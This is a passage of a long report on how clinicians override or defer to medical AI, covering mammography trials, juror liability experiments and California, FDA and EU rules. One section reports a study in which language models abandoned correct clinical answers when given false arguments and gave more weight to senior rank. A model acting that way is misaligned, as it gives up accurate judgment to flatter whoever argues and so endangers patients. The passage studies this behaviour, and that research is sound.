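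Dividing the work would change the dispute about autonomy. A radiologist reading alone has no software output to override and no agreement rate to worry about. When the software reads alone, nobody can decline its output, and the judgment that matters is made earlier, by whoever wrote the allocation rule. Nurses' unions would probably see software reading alone as the most complete default pathway.

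The calculation depends on the radiologists' mistakes in combining the evidence, which may be correctable. Without those mistakes, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI, and 48% of participants already did better with AI on average. The AI in the experiment dates from 2019 and was given only the image. A current system that also used the patient's history might take over more of the cases assigned to radiologists, because the history was part of what made their judgment valuable.

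Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experimenters, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since proposed ways to put the idea into practice. Rajpurkar told RSNA that radiologists are "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it". RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three arrangements: the AI works first, the doctor works first, or the hospital allocates whole cases to one or the other. A trauma centre might let the AI go first on chest X-rays overnight and have the doctor go first when teaching residents. Only allocating whole cases removes the need to combine two opinions, because in the other arrangements one party still sees the other's work.

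### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest trial of partially dividing the work took place in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1–9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Early results reported by ecancer showed that screening with AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers, without more false positives.

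Some cancers grow too slowly to cause harm, so finding more cancers does not by itself show that women benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and that come to light before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reporting 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

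The 12% reduction in interval cancers reported in headlines could easily be due to chance, so it does not establish that AI prevents them. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20% as "non-inferior", and the result only just met that standard.

Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. These rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against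 89), but the researchers present that comparison as descriptive.

The trial supports replacing the second radiologist for most women. It did not test replacing both, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Lund University notes that the radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas, so this was the kind of assisted reading that Agarwal and colleagues found rarely worthwhile. The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the marks and how much from sending the riskiest mammograms to two readers. It does show that radiologists assisted by software that is usually right can do well overall, even though assisted readers in experiments have followed the software's mistakes.

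### Whether AI has to replace some reading to pay for itself

If a radiologist still reads every scan in full, the hospital pays for both the radiologist and the software. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which detections are false. Isabel Molwitz told RSNA that savings are most likely when AI replaces scarce staff time or reduces follow-up imaging.

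AI can save money without replacing any reading, although some people argue that it can't. Molwitz's second route to savings is better accuracy, and the radiologists at Northwestern saved time with AI-drafted reports while still checking every X-ray. But a hospital that buys detection software and changes nothing else may well end up with higher costs and longer readings.

Chest X-rays are the obvious place to start replacing human readers with AI. In Delve's *For AI to reshape radiology, policymakers need to act*, a Canadian radiologist estimates that some 90% of X-rays taken outside hospital wards are easy to read, because they show either nothing wrong or an unmistakable problem, and that someone early in training could draft the report in under a minute. Each costs taxpayers around $10 in fees.

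*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews software that works without a radiologist. One study it covers compared AI with radiologists on two sets of images. The table applies that study's results to a hypothetical batch of 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them abnormal, in which radiologists read every X-ray the software does not clear.

| | First set of images | Second set of images |
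|---|---|---|
| Share of abnormal X-rays the AI detected | 98% | 95% |
| Share of normal X-rays the AI cleared | 38% | 71% |
| X-rays that no radiologist would need to read | 344 | 644 |
| Abnormal X-rays among them | 2 | 5 |
| Abnormal X-rays radiologists would miss reading all 1,000 | 52 | 46 |

The software wrongly clears very few patients, but on the first set it leaves almost two-thirds of the work to the radiologists. The radiologists' miss rates look too high to represent ordinary practice, perhaps because the studies counted minor abnormalities that a radiologist would not usually report. The radiologists would also miss some of the abnormal X-rays the software passed on to them. The review found only one study of costs, which reported a 43.7% reduction over five months.

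The effect on radiologists' total workload would be smaller than these figures, as with mammograms in Norway, because radiologists spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

### Rare cases, accountability and lost skill

Average accuracy reveals little about how well software detects rare diseases. Suppose software clears a million X-rays, and one patient in 10,000 has a disease it cannot recognise. It misses all 100 of them, but its overall accuracy falls by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Allocating cases by the AI's confidence may not help, because the software can assign high confidence to its reading of an image unlike anything in its training data. If radiologists checked a random sample of 1,000 cleared X-rays, they would find common errors, but the sample would probably include none of these patients.

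This objection shows why hospitals need to know what else might be on the image, but it does not prove that radiologists should read everything, because they miss rare diseases too. Agarwal and colleagues allocated cases according to one finding at a time, and an X-ray that the software correctly clears of cloudy lungs may still show a broken rib. *Reconfiguring work* makes a related objection, that a list of separate tasks leaves out much of the work radiologists do when they interpret images in the light of the patient's history, deal with uncertainty and consult other doctors.

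AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* argues that removing the radiologist leaves the hospital, the doctor and the vendor to dispute who is accountable. It adds that radiologists' salaries make up less than 1% of hospital operating costs, so the savings would be small. The small savings matter less where radiologists are scarce, because patients waiting weeks for a result need someone or something to read the scan. A radiologist's signature also gives limited accountability if the radiologist had only a few seconds to look. Regulators already allow some software to work without a physician reading the image, including IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, so they do not treat the accountability problem as insoluble.

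The third objection, loss of skill, also applies to software that only assists clinicians. Dividing the work could particularly affect trainees, because they learn what a normal chest looks like by reading many normal X-rays, and software would take those first. But dividing the work might preserve more skill than assisting radiologists with every case, because they would still read the difficult scans without prompts from software. A department could also keep some routine X-rays for teaching, though this would reduce the saving.

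### When the software gives way to the clinician

So far, the software has had a fixed output, which the clinician could accept or reject. But clinicians can argue with a large language model, and the model may change its answer. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (August 2026), Zhu, Pan and colleagues tested how readily this happens, using 308 multiple-choice questions based on common clinical cases and three models: GPT-4o, from 2024, and the newer Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5.

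In the main test of reasoning, GPT-4o answered a question, and the researchers then told it that it was wrong and named another answer, in some versions with reasons. They had GPT-4o write the plausible but false arguments for wrong answers.

| Message to GPT-4o | Correct answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became correct |
|---|---|---|
| Another answer, with no reasons or professional title | 1.2% | 19.6% |
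| Another answer from a senior clinician, with no reasons | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| Another answer with reasons | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Another answer from a senior clinician, with reasons | 38.7% | 97.8% |

The reasons given for wrong answers were false, and those given for correct answers were valid. GPT-4o accepted valid reasons about three times as often as false ones, but the false ones still led it to give up nearly a third of its correct answers. In a separate test, it was about as confident after being persuaded of a wrong answer as after reaching a correct one.

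Suppose a clinician disagrees with the model 100 times, gives reasons each time and is right in half of the cases. At the rates in the third row, the model would switch to the clinician's answer in about 47 of the 50 cases where the clinician was right and 16 of the 50 where the clinician was wrong. A switch would therefore raise the chance that the clinician was right from 50% to about 75%, which is useful but well short of the 90% needed to reject a clot flag in the earlier example. If the model kept its answer, the chance would fall to about 9%. An unchanged answer therefore deserves more weight from a clinician than agreement after an argument. These figures come from one older model answering exam-style questions, and real clinicians' mistaken arguments may be more or less persuasive than GPT-4o's.

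A hospital that recorded only the final answer would count all 63 disagreements as agreements. The 16 mistaken overrides among them would look like decisions the software supported.

The models also gave more weight to rank. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a wrong answer in 5.6% of cases when it came from a medical student and in 14.9% when it came from a specialist. Both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o were slightly less accurate when told that a medical student had chosen the correct answer than when given no suggestion. Zhu and colleagues did not test nurses, but a model that behaved this way might discount a correct warning from someone in Adam Hart's position and then defer to the senior clinician who had dismissed it.

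## Who is blamed, and what the law protects

A clinician who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong risks a lawsuit as well as discipline. In a malpractice case, the court decides whether the clinician met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful colleague would have done in similar circumstances. Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases.

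### A missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in NEJM AI in June 2025. More than 1,300 adults read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed abnormality, either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions, the radiologist had not used AI. In others, the AI had also missed the abnormality, or had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Bernstein concluded that if radiologists miss something AI correctly finds, it "could be worse for them" than if they had missed it without AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

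The same team ran a follow-up with 282 new participants, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Participants read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. An AI flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. A physician therefore gave a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleed worse and caused permanent brain damage. Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The rest read that the radiologist had looked twice, before and after seeing it.

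| Brain-bleed case | Experiment | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 2025 | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 2025 | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | 2025 | 73% |
| The AI found the bleed, and participants knew how often its flags were false | 2025 | 49% |
| The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan once | 2026 | 75% |
| The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan twice | 2026 | 53% |

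The same mistake looked considerably worse when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI flag. Agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little protection, since the difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance. The follow-up found the same penalty for disagreeing, and a second reading removed most of it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports counts of 106 of 142 participants after one reading and 74 of 140 after two.

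A second reading takes time, so a department whose targets allow only one reading deprives its radiologists of a good defence. But the second reading may help the radiologist in court more than it helps the patient. In the Milan mammography experiment, radiologists who formed their own opinion first were almost as likely to follow a wrong rating as those who saw the rating first.

Participants in these experiments read a short summary online, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

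No group read about a radiologist who accepted a false flag, so the comparison most relevant to a clinician deciding about a flag is missing. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that jurors would find against the radiologist in 73% of cases after a wrong override and 50% after a wrong acceptance, and that patients are equally likely to sue over either. If p is the radiologist's confidence that the flag is wrong, the risk from overriding is 73 × (1 − p) and the risk from accepting is 50 × p. Overriding is then safer for the radiologist only when p exceeds 73/(73 + 50), or 59%.

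Patients are probably much less likely to sue over a needless extra scan than over a missed bleed. If they sued a tenth as often, the threshold would be about 94%. That is close to the 90% that was best for the patient in the earlier lung-clot example, so fear of a lawsuit does not always lead to worse care. It does more harm when the abnormality is minor and the follow-up is risky or unpleasant. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for radiologists, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result.

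### When the software recommends standard care

A separate series of experiments concerned treatment instead of detection. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested a worry among legal scholars that malpractice law would deter doctors from following AI advice that departs from usual practice. They gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and the patient came to harm.

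Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with new American participants and added German adults and German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The physicians stood in for the court-appointed medical experts whose opinions often decide German malpractice cases. In every version, a chemotherapy dose harmed a woman with ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

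| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | No | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

Among the Americans, giving the dose the AI recommended raised the rating by 0.42 points, giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points, and each effect was independent of the other. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the doctor could do only one of these, so the two effects roughly cancelled out and participants rated accepting and rejecting the advice about the same. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors keep their discretion in such cases.

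A doctor who rejected the AI's recommendation of the standard dose departed from both the AI's advice and standard care, and received the lowest rating in all three groups. Clinicians who reject a sepsis alert are usually in this position, because the bundle attached to the alert is standard care. Someone like Adam Hart would have to persuade a jury that the usual volume of fluid is not the standard of care for a patient on dialysis. An expert witness could probably make that case if the patient's catheter was in plain view. A clinician who rejected the alert because of a patient's colour or manner would find that decision harder to defend.

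The differences were modest, and even the lowest average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not generally regard rejecting the AI as unreasonable. The results also come from a single invented case. The researchers excluded nearly half of the 2,291 American participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks.

### Whether fear of lawsuits changes decisions

The juror experiments suggest that clinicians have a reason to follow the software, but not that they act on that reason. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians, whose legal worries did not all give them reason to agree with the AI. All ten were concerned that a doctor who relied on AI without thinking critically could be negligent. One said that keeping to institutional guidelines "protects you from liability". Another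 worried about the legal effect of documenting whether they had accepted or rejected a recommendation.

Some hospitals already keep AI findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. A patient's lawyer could later find a flag that the radiologist had rejected. The same article cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast radiologists named fear of lawsuits in general, not specifically over AI, as a source of stress. In a European survey, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for AI errors and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

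*Explainability matters* (2025) argues that opaque software gives doctors a defensive reason to follow its output, regardless of its accuracy. The argument seems sound for a doctor who cannot explain why an output is wrong, but it is a prediction about behaviour rather than an observed result.

Economic models show that more liability can also make doctors more careful. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, imagines a doctor who can confirm an AI diagnosis in five minutes with 90% accuracy or make an independent one in ten minutes with 95% accuracy. The doctor pays a share of the cost of any error. Independent diagnosis is worth the effort to the doctor when:

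share of liability × cost of an error × gain in accuracy > extra effort

If an error costs 2,000 and the extra effort is valued at 60, the share must exceed 60/(2,000 × 0.05), or 60%. But the company running the service minimises its own costs by setting the share at 40%, so its doctors quickly confirm what the AI proposes.

Xiao assumes that the doctor working alone is more accurate than the AI. If the AI were equally accurate, no share of liability would make independent diagnosis worthwhile for the doctor. The model also leaves out the extra blame that mock jurors placed on doctors who disagreed with AI. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) reaches a different result by including the developer. In that model, doctors may use AI too little at intermediate levels of liability because they fear being sued. At high levels, they may use it too much because liability has pushed the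 developer to make the product more accurate.

Fear of blame therefore probably encourages agreement most when the software recommends standard treatment and the hospital records its output. No one knows how often clinicians go along with software against their own judgment for this reason. The lung-clot data can't be used to find out, because they don't distinguish radiologists who accept a flag out of caution from those who believe it.

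### Who clinicians and patients expect to blame

In *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) report on Shared CAIRE, a British project in which 21 doctors held mock consultations with actors playing patients. The doctors had to decide whether someone with diabetes should start insulin, or whether to advise a pregnant woman to have a caesarean. In most consultations they had what looked like an AI tool, although the researchers had written its outputs in advance. Some of its advice conflicted with clinical guidance.

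The doctors expected to be liable if the patient came to harm. The actors agreed when surveyed after 53 consultations, naming the clinician most often, then the patient, then the AI, whichever type of tool the doctor had used. Several doctors found disagreement with the tool uncomfortable, and one said it "made me second guess myself quite a lot".

The white paper's foreword overstates the findings when it describes "universal agreement" that the clinician will be liable. When outside clinicians reviewed transcripts of the consultations, only 30 of their 67 answers (45%) placed responsibility with the clinician. Another 18 fell under "other", including seven saying it would depend on the type of harm and four naming the hospital trust.

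The expectation also does not exactly match who pays. When an NHS hospital doctor is negligent, their employing trust normally pays the compensation. The doctor's personal risk is mainly to their reputation and licence to practise, which may be enough to influence a decision. One participant mentioned putting their registration "on the line".

Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", absorbing blame that should fall on developers and hospitals, much like Elish's moral crumple zones. They propose that AI tools provide information but not treatment recommendations until Britain reforms its product liability law. Clinicians might then have to justify rejecting fewer recommendations, but they also have to explain a high risk score if a patient later dies. The intensive care physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment also chose better treatments with one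 clear recommendation than with a list of treatments to avoid. The MPS Foundation, which funded the project, has links to an organisation that defends doctors against claims. Lawton and colleagues also cite the 2021 juror study as evidence that jurors prefer doctors to accept even nonstandard AI advice, but the study found no meaningful difference.

In late October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) in the United States published a brief on liability for clinical AI, assigning separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the software. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the association's argument that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the software's development and deployment is outside their control. The association also criticised vendors'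 indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Under these clauses, one party agrees to cover another's legal losses, which can leave a hospital or practice paying for a fault in the vendor's product.

Two weeks later, Axios ran the headline *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* over an article on how AI is blurring the boundaries of negligence (Bettelheim, 2026). A shield would free physicians from liability, while the division in the AMA's brief leaves them answerable for their own part. The association represents physicians, so it has an interest in how liability is divided, but its principle of matching responsibility to control is hard to fault. Dividing liability would reduce what a physician owes after a mistake, but it would not necessarily stop jurors from judging a physician who mistakenly overrode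 the AI more harshly than one who mistakenly agreed with it.

### What AB 2575 would have protected

California's legislature passed AB 2575 on 31 August 2026. The final text had two parts, one on employer retaliation and one on lawsuits. It no longer contained the duty, which hospitals had objected to, to give staff information about each system.

The first part kept the ban on retaliation "based solely on" a direct patient care worker's override of a system's output or reliance on it. Without protection for reliance, a hospital could have made a scapegoat of a nurse who followed a mistaken alert. The Labor Commissioner would have handled complaints and could have issued citations and ordered temporary relief.

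The word "solely" in the bill would have left employers room to discipline clinicians for the consequences of an override, such as the time it took. Suppose a nurse declines a sepsis alert, spends 20 minutes checking that the patient is safe and misses a deadline for other work. If the hospital disciplines the nurse for the missed deadline, as it would any colleague, the override is not the sole reason, even though it caused the delay. An employer with a target like naviHealth's could say that it was punishing a poor monthly total, not any one decision.

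Under the bill, workers would still have had to follow their employer's written policies, except policies that required them to accept a system's output, defer to it or not override it. Following such a policy would not have counted as one of the worker's duties, so a hospital could not have used the policy to justify a penalty.

Some policies would have been easy to classify. A rule that nurses must examine every flagged patient within 15 minutes would have remained binding, because it leaves them free to reject the alert, but a rule against overriding the sepsis score would not have. A protocol that requires two litres of fluid for every patient the system flags is harder to classify. A hospital could call it an ordinary treatment protocol, while a nurse could say it requires deference to the system's output. Hart's dispute was about such a protocol, and the text does not make clear which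 reading is right.

The protection might also not have covered many physicians. It applied to employers, and many California physicians work for separate medical groups rather than for the hospital whose protocols they follow. The bill also did not define "direct patient care", so a radiologist reading scans in another building could not have been sure that it applied to them.

### Blaming the clinician for failing to override

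The second part of AB 2575 concerned superseding causes. A superseding cause is a later event that the law treats as breaking the link between a defendant's fault and the harm, so that the defendant is no longer liable. If faulty software recommends a dangerous dose, a nurse misses the error and the patient is injured, the developer might argue that the nurse's failure to override the software was a superseding cause and that the developer therefore owes the patient nothing.

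California already prevents defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously. The state's AB 2575 bill would also have stopped anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical decision support system from escaping liability by blaming the human involved.

Developers and hospitals could still have asked a jury to divide the fault. If the jury assigned 60% to the developer and 40% to the nurse, the developer would have been liable for its 60%. The bill also allowed defendants to show that they had taken reasonable precautions, such as warning the hospital about the software's limits. Existing rules would still have governed malpractice suits against licensed clinicians, so a patient could have sued a clinician for carelessly overriding or accepting the software's advice.

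This part resembles what the AMA asked for a month after the veto. Its California counterpart had nonetheless opposed the bill.

### The governor's objection

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September because the Labor Commissioner lacks clinical expertise. As Nonalgorithmic notes, his veto message did not discuss the bill's part on superseding causes, so his view of it is unknown. The Assembly had approved the final version by 51 votes to 16, three votes short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

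Under the bill, the Commissioner would have decided whether an employer had retaliated, without having to rule on whether the worker had met the standard of care. The decision would not have settled any malpractice case or action against a clinician's licence. Courts and licensing boards would still have decided those.

This answers much of the governor's concern, but not all of it. Suppose a hospital says it suspended a nurse for failing to examine a patient, and the nurse says the real reason was the override. The Commissioner could compare how the hospital had treated other nurses who failed to examine patients, or check whether managers had complained before anyone knew about the override. Neither requires medical expertise. But if there are no similar cases, the Commissioner would have to judge whether the hospital's criticism of the care was plausible, which is partly a clinical question.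 The bill allowed evidence on this point but did not provide for an independent medical opinion. A later bill could give the clinical question to a panel of nurses and physicians and leave the Commissioner to determine the employer's motive.

### "Reasonable steps" under AB 1979

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff can still exercise independent professional judgment when a decision support system informs a patient's care. It appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws signed this year.

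The duty is broader than AB 2575's ban on retaliation. It applies to the organisation before anything goes wrong, and it covers nurses as well as physicians. An "ability" to exercise judgment could reasonably include having enough time to examine a patient, or having a physician on call who can change a protocol order at night. A hospital that gave a nurse 40 alerts to check in a shift and no time to check them would struggle to show that it had protected the nurse's judgment.

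But the law does not define which steps are reasonable, and its enforcement provisions are narrow. The state's medical boards can act against physicians who violate it, and licensing boards can seek court orders when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. No provision deals specifically with a hospital that leaves its nurses too little time, and the law has no complaint procedure for someone punished by a hospital for an override. Other regulators keep their existing powers. In its *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of a July version with the same central duty, the Medical Board of California expected only "minor and absorbable" enforcement costs apart from possible litigation, so it does not seem to have expected many cases.

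AB 1979 also bars organisations from letting AI independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. This could prevent the division of work that Agarwal and colleagues calculated, in which software reads some X-rays alone. A radiologist's judgment would remain part of every reading, but patients might wait longer for the result. The ban protects clinicians' role more firmly than their freedom within it, since an organisation would probably comply even if its rushed radiologists signed whatever the AI drafted.

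### The FDA's test of independent review

Since 2016, US federal law has exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. It must also meet other conditions, including that it does not analyse medical images. Most radiology tools that detect or mark findings are therefore regulated as devices, even if a clinician can review the basis of their results.

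The exemption gives developers a reason to make the disclosures that the FDA recommends in its 2026 guidance. These disclosures can help clinicians recognise when the software has left out something important. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for a review. A sepsis alert that calls for immediate treatment would probably be excluded for this reason.

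The test also depends on the developer's intended use. A hospital may buy software that offers a reviewable risk score and then attach a compulsory protocol to it. Lawton and colleagues warn against this, which turns an informational tool into one that in effect recommends treatment. The FDA regulates products, not hospital staffing or the treatment of employees, so its test cannot stop a manager from penalising a clinician who reviewed the evidence and disagreed.

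### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act place duties on developers of high-risk AI systems and on hospitals that use them. High-risk systems generally include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. The Act separately lists software for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 14 comes closer than any of the American rules to describing the override, but it mainly sets requirements for the product, so a developer could satisfy part of it with a working "reject" button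 even if clinicians had no time to use it.

Article 26 requires a hospital using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that assigned a junior nurse to oversee sepsis software, but did not let the nurse depart from its recommendations, would struggle to show that the nurse had the required authority. "Support" might include time, but the Act sets no minimum and leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources. Hospitals must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These logs could help people judge whether overrides were sound, but could also expose clinicians to blame.

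These duties do not yet bind hospitals. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most hospital decision support that counts as a medical device would come under the 2028 date.

Neither article protects a clinician from discipline after an override, although national employment law may. A separate 2024 EU directive on defective products addresses part of the liability problem. It explicitly covers software and should make it easier for injured patients to claim against developers. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It does not apply in Britain, where Lawton and colleagues had called for a similar reform.

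### The four conditions compared

The table shows how far each rule secures the conditions for declining a recommendation in practice.

| Rule | Information | Time | Authority | Protection from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2575 (vetoed) | No | No | Partly: a policy requiring acceptance would not bind the worker | Yes, if the override was the employer's only reason |
| AB 1979 (signed) | Not expressly | Possibly, as a "reasonable step" | Yes, as a general duty on the organisation | Not expressly |
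| FDA test (in force) | Yes, for software that qualifies for the exemption | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (postponed) | Yes | Possibly, as "necessary support" | Yes, for the people assigned to oversight | No |

Time is the condition these rules protect least, and the other conditions lose much of their value without it. A radiologist with an explanation of the AI's output, full authority over the report and a guarantee against discipline still needs several minutes to look again at a doubtful scan. Legislators may have avoided setting a minimum time because the right amount varies so much between a chest X-ray and a patient in septic shock. A court or regulator could eventually read a time requirement into AB 1979's "reasonable steps", perhaps after a patient is harmed on an understaffed shift. Until then, a California hospital can cut its radiologists' hours to match the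 time it expects software to save without breaking any explicit limit in these rules.

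## Which workplace and design safeguards work

A law can forbid hospitals to punish clinicians for overriding an AI recommendation, but hospitals have to arrange the interface, shifts and follow-up so that clinicians can override it. Most of the experiments test the interface, probably because researchers can change it more easily than a staffing plan.

### Deciding before seeing the software's answer

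A commit-first design asks clinicians to record their own view before they see the software's. In the Milan mammography experiment, this gave almost no protection against wrong ratings. A study of radiology residents, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, suggests why. The residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's assessment and could then revise their answers. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and others because they trusted its judgment more than their own. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so they may have become surer without looking at the image again.

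Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can also make people stubborn. In an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who had to register a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were less likely to consult a colleague when they disagreed with it.

If the software is very good, delaying its advice may reduce accuracy somewhat. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a randomised trial in which clinicians scored 75% on diagnostic cases with conventional resources, 82% when they saw the AI's opinion second and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87%. The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the AI first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

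The "safety net" in the German breast-screening programme is a version of commit-first that takes less time. The alert appears only if a radiologist has judged a scan normal and the software rates it highly suspicious. Among 260,739 women screened with AI support, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women whose alerts they accepted had cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The median reading time was 69 seconds longer for scans with alerts than for unclassified ones. If each alert added that much, the total was about 43 hours, or 13 minutes for each cancer. That excludes follow-up tests, and a second radiologist might have found some of the cancers anyway.

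The radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, so they did not simply defer to the software. But the safety net cannot help when the software misses a cancer, and the software labels many scans as normal before a radiologist opens them.

Clinicians may also correct a machine more readily than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a wrong first reading came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader than with a person (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

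Having clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the AI's result has benefits besides accuracy. It leaves a record of what they thought unaided, and mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan first. Patients may prefer it too. In the second of two experiments reported in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants' aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician had formed an independent view first.

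### Making refusal as easy as acceptance

On many screens, a clinician can accept a recommendation with one click but must justify refusing it. In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) notes that some clinicians feel they must explain more when they ignore AI guidance than when they follow it. Designers could address this by requiring the same number of clicks for both choices and asking for a reason for both or neither. A hospital that wants reasons could request them for a random tenth of all decisions, which would also show why clinicians accept recommendations.

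Modi recommends making overrides easy to record, but this is a management proposal rather than a trial result. The default-order trials make it plausible that clinicians would act differently if accepting and overriding a recommendation took equal effort. They do not show that the resulting decisions would be better, and a radiologist would still need minutes to look at a scan again, however the screen is designed.

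Showing clinicians the reasons behind AI advice is a popular proposal with mixed results. Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that tools should identify the specific signals that triggered an alert. That would have given Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse at UC Davis, specific reasons to agree or disagree with. But the physicians in the London sepsis simulation did not look at the explanation significantly more when the advice was unsafe, and the benefit of heat maps in Milan may have come partly from practice. Long explanations also take time to read, though a line naming the abnormal results behind an alert would take much less.

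### Withholding doubtful outputs

Under selective prediction, the software withholds its output when that output is likely to mislead, and the clinician is told to decide alone. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that clinicians then decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states.

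Each clinician assessed nine real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply the body with enough oxygen. They decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease; a patient could have more than one. They had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all the software's predictions or only the less doubtful ones, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. About 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. The table covers only the conditions with doubtful predictions.

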